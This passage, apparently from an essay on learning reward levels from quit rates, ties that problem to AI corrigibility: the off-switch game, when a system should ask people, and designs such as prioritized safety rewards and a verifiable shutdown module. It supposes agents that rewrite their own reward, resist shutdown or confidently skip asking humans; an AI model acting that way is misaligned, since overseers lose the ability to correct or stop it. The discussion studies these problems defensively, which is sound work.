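To narrow the range further, an observer needs other evidence, such as the behavior of people who face different exits. Knowing only the difference between the exit payoffs is not enough. A bonus of 1 for everyone who leaves raises the quit rate from 1% to about 2.4%, whether K was 0 or −5. The observer needs to know either the payoff of one exit or the ratio between the payoffs. For example, if one payoff is known to be twice the other, the observer can distinguish K = 0 from K = −5, because doubling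 0 changes nothing while doubling −5 almost stops people from leaving. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) considers both kinds of assumption for firms: a scrap value that the researcher knows, and one that doubles whenever the variables that determine it double.

Using this evidence also means assuming that people with different exits get the same reward per step. Workers with poor alternatives may have had to accept worse jobs, and an observer who ignored this would attribute the effect of the worse jobs to the poor alternatives, or the reverse.

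Comparing clips of different lengths doesn't require anyone to leave, but it has the problems already described. People must agree on what follows the shorter clip, and detecting a weak preference takes many answers.

The system could also ask people whether they would rather not have taken the job. They may misremember the job or feel that they ought to like it, but the question at least concerns the right alternative, which is never having taken it. An active learner, a program that chooses its own questions, should choose one whose expected answer differs between K = 0 and K = −5. Asking whether someone wants to leave now would be useless, because the expected answer is the same for both.

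In the off-switch game, a reliable answer is worth 0.2 on average when the two values of K are equally likely, so the system should ask only if asking burdens the person by less than that. If the system gives K = 0 a probability of 90%, the answer is worth 0.04. A system that is confident for bad reasons will therefore rarely ask, and designers may have to require it to ask before it starts many new episodes at once.

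Another remedy is to avoid decisions that depend on the level. Gao recommends stating the target as observable quantities where possible, such as how often people choose an option. Such a system could predict when people will leave a job, or help them leave through the usual exit, but it couldn't judge whether others should start. Always declining to start new episodes would give up 4.61 each time if K is 0. The system could instead describe the job and leave the decision to the person, who doesn't have to infer K from a quit rate.

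Designers can try to make the decision to shut down independent of the task reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that can rewrite their own reward or turn themselves off, after which they receive a reward of 0 forever. It proves that no single reward function meets all five standard criteria for accepting correction across environments where agents have these options. It proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so that the system consults its task reward only after satisfying the safety rewards. A wrong level in the task reward then couldn't outweigh an order to shut down, although the designers would still have to specify the safety rewards correctly. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately from the rest of the system. The module would have to work even when the learned reward is wrong,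 and the system would need some incentive to keep it.
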